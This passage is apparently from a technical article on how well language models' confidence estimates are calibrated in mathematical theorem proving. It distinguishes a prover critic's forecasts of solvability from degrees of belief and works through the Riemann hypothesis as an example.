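Some of the overconfidence is probably due to the optimizer's curse, because the model picked conjectures that it had rated itself likely to solve. The experiment doesn't measure how accurate the model's probabilities would be on conjectures that someone else had chosen, or on those it rated below 0.5.

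Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often treated a plausible reduction as a proof. It assigned a probability of 0.85 to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It then reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain numbers. Lean verified the reduction, but the model could not prove the conditions, which would count as open subgoals in a theorem prover.

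The model's probabilities were forecasts of whether each conjecture would be settled, and a counterexample counted as a success, so they were not meant as credences in the conjectures. For example, one conjecture that was excluded as already solved stated that a weighted surface area of convex bodies is at most 2. The model had already refuted it with a high-dimensional cube, and gave it a probability of 0.99. That was right as a forecast, but reading it as a credence would mean near-certainty in a false conjecture.

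### Confidence before and after an attempt

A model can give a confidence estimate before it tries a problem or after it has an answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two and finds a large difference in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 before solving, no better than chance, and 0.791 after. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models, with 1,800 samples in each subject. The improvement was generally modest and was largest in mathematics.

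Once a prover has a complete formal proof, Lean can check it, so the model's confidence no longer matters. The prover needs an estimate earlier, before it spends its budget on a lemma, which is when stated confidence was least informative. The router by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues avoids part of this problem by waiting for two failed attempts, but those attempts use compute.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests confidence on a task closer to proving a lemma. Models had to fill gaps in proofs and state how confident they were in their answers. For many models, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest when they were most confident. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception, with a gap of only 0.05 in the highest confidence band. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was loose, so a model's skill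 at proofs doesn't reliably predict its calibration.

These studies measured whether a model's own answer was correct or whether it would settle a problem, not its degree of belief in a mathematical statement. To elicit that, researchers would have to ask how likely the statement is to be true, regardless of who might prove it, and then wait for proofs or disproofs from any source. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, other people settled three of the conjectures that the model had failed to settle, so a forecast of truth could be scored on those three as well.

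### The critic as believer and as forecaster

If Lean accepts only proofs of true statements, a prover can succeed only on true goals. Solvability is then a product:

solvability = credence × reach

Reach is the probability that the prover finds a proof within its budget if the goal is true. The table gives three invented examples.

| Goal | Credence | Reach | Solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inequality that may be false | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
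| Harder lemma | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Well-supported conjecture | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The first row supports reading a critic's estimates as implicit degrees of belief. When the prover can prove nearly every true goal of a certain kind, predicting its success is almost the same as predicting truth. Even for harder goals, a critic can't predict success well without learning some signs of falsehood, because the prover never proves false goals. However, the second goal is much more likely to be true than the first, and a critic that estimates only solvability won't show this difference because the two goals are nearly equally solvable.

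The way critics are trained favours reading their estimates as forecasts of whether the prover will succeed. In logical induction's market, a share in an unproved statement keeps its value as long as the statement may be true. GPT-f instead labels every unproved goal as negative, so a critic that learned these labels perfectly would be right to rate a true but unreachable goal close to 0. HyperTree Proof Search gives some unproved goals soft targets, but these come from the critic's own ratings.

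Solvability estimates still limit credence. A goal is at least as likely to be true as the prover is to prove it, and at least as likely to be false as the prover is to disprove it. If accurate estimates are 0.3 for a goal and 0.2 for its negation, a consistent credence in the goal lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The limits are close together if the prover settles nearly every goal, and widen to 0 and 1 if it settles none.

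Researchers could narrow the range for a whole class of goals by measuring the prover's reach. Suppose the prover proves 28% of a class of untested goals and 40% of similar statements already known to be true. Dividing 0.28 by 0.40 suggests that 70% of the class is true. The calculation assumes that the known statements are as hard for the prover as the true goals in the class, which is difficult to ensure. Textbook theorems are probably easier than the subgoals of an unfinished proof, because the prover has seen many of them or similar theorems in training. Using them would make the measured reach too high and the estimated share of true goals too low.

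### The Riemann hypothesis before its proof

The two readings differ most for a conjecture that mathematicians believe but a prover can't prove. Until recently the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous example. It says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues cited it as an unproved conjecture with considerable evidence in its favour.

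On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

In 2022, a mathematician might have given the hypothesis a credence of 0.95 and its negation 0.05. A critic for Evariste, the prover that used HyperTree Proof Search, should have rated both close to 0, because Evariste had almost no chance of proving either. Its budget in Lean was 5,000 expansions, and each expansion contributes at most one tactic to a finished proof, so a single search couldn't have found a proof of more than 5,000 tactics. A much shorter proof than Alpöge's may exist, but nobody knows of one.

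| | Riemann hypothesis | Negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence (illustrative) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Solvability for Evariste | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A search that used the credence would have made bad choices. Many theorems follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose Evariste could prove such a theorem either from the hypothesis or from two independent lemmas, each with a solvability of 0.5. A search using credence would rate the first plan at 0.95, choose it, and use its budget on a subgoal it could never prove. A search using solvability would choose the second plan, which has a 25% chance of success.

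A mathematician deciding whether to build on the theorem before it was proved would have needed the credence. Evariste's near-zero rating would have given no reason to doubt the theorem, and a failed search would have given almost none. If the theorem's reach (the chance that the search finds a proof if the theorem is true) was 0.0001, failure would have lowered a credence of 0.95 by about 0.000005. For a goal with a reach of 0.9, failure would lower the same credence to about 0.66.

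An actual critic might have produced neither of these numbers. Lean's mathematical library defines the hypothesis, so the whole goal can be written as the single word `RiemannHypothesis`. A critic that scores statements by length and form, as Quarry's does, could easily have rated it among the simplest goals.
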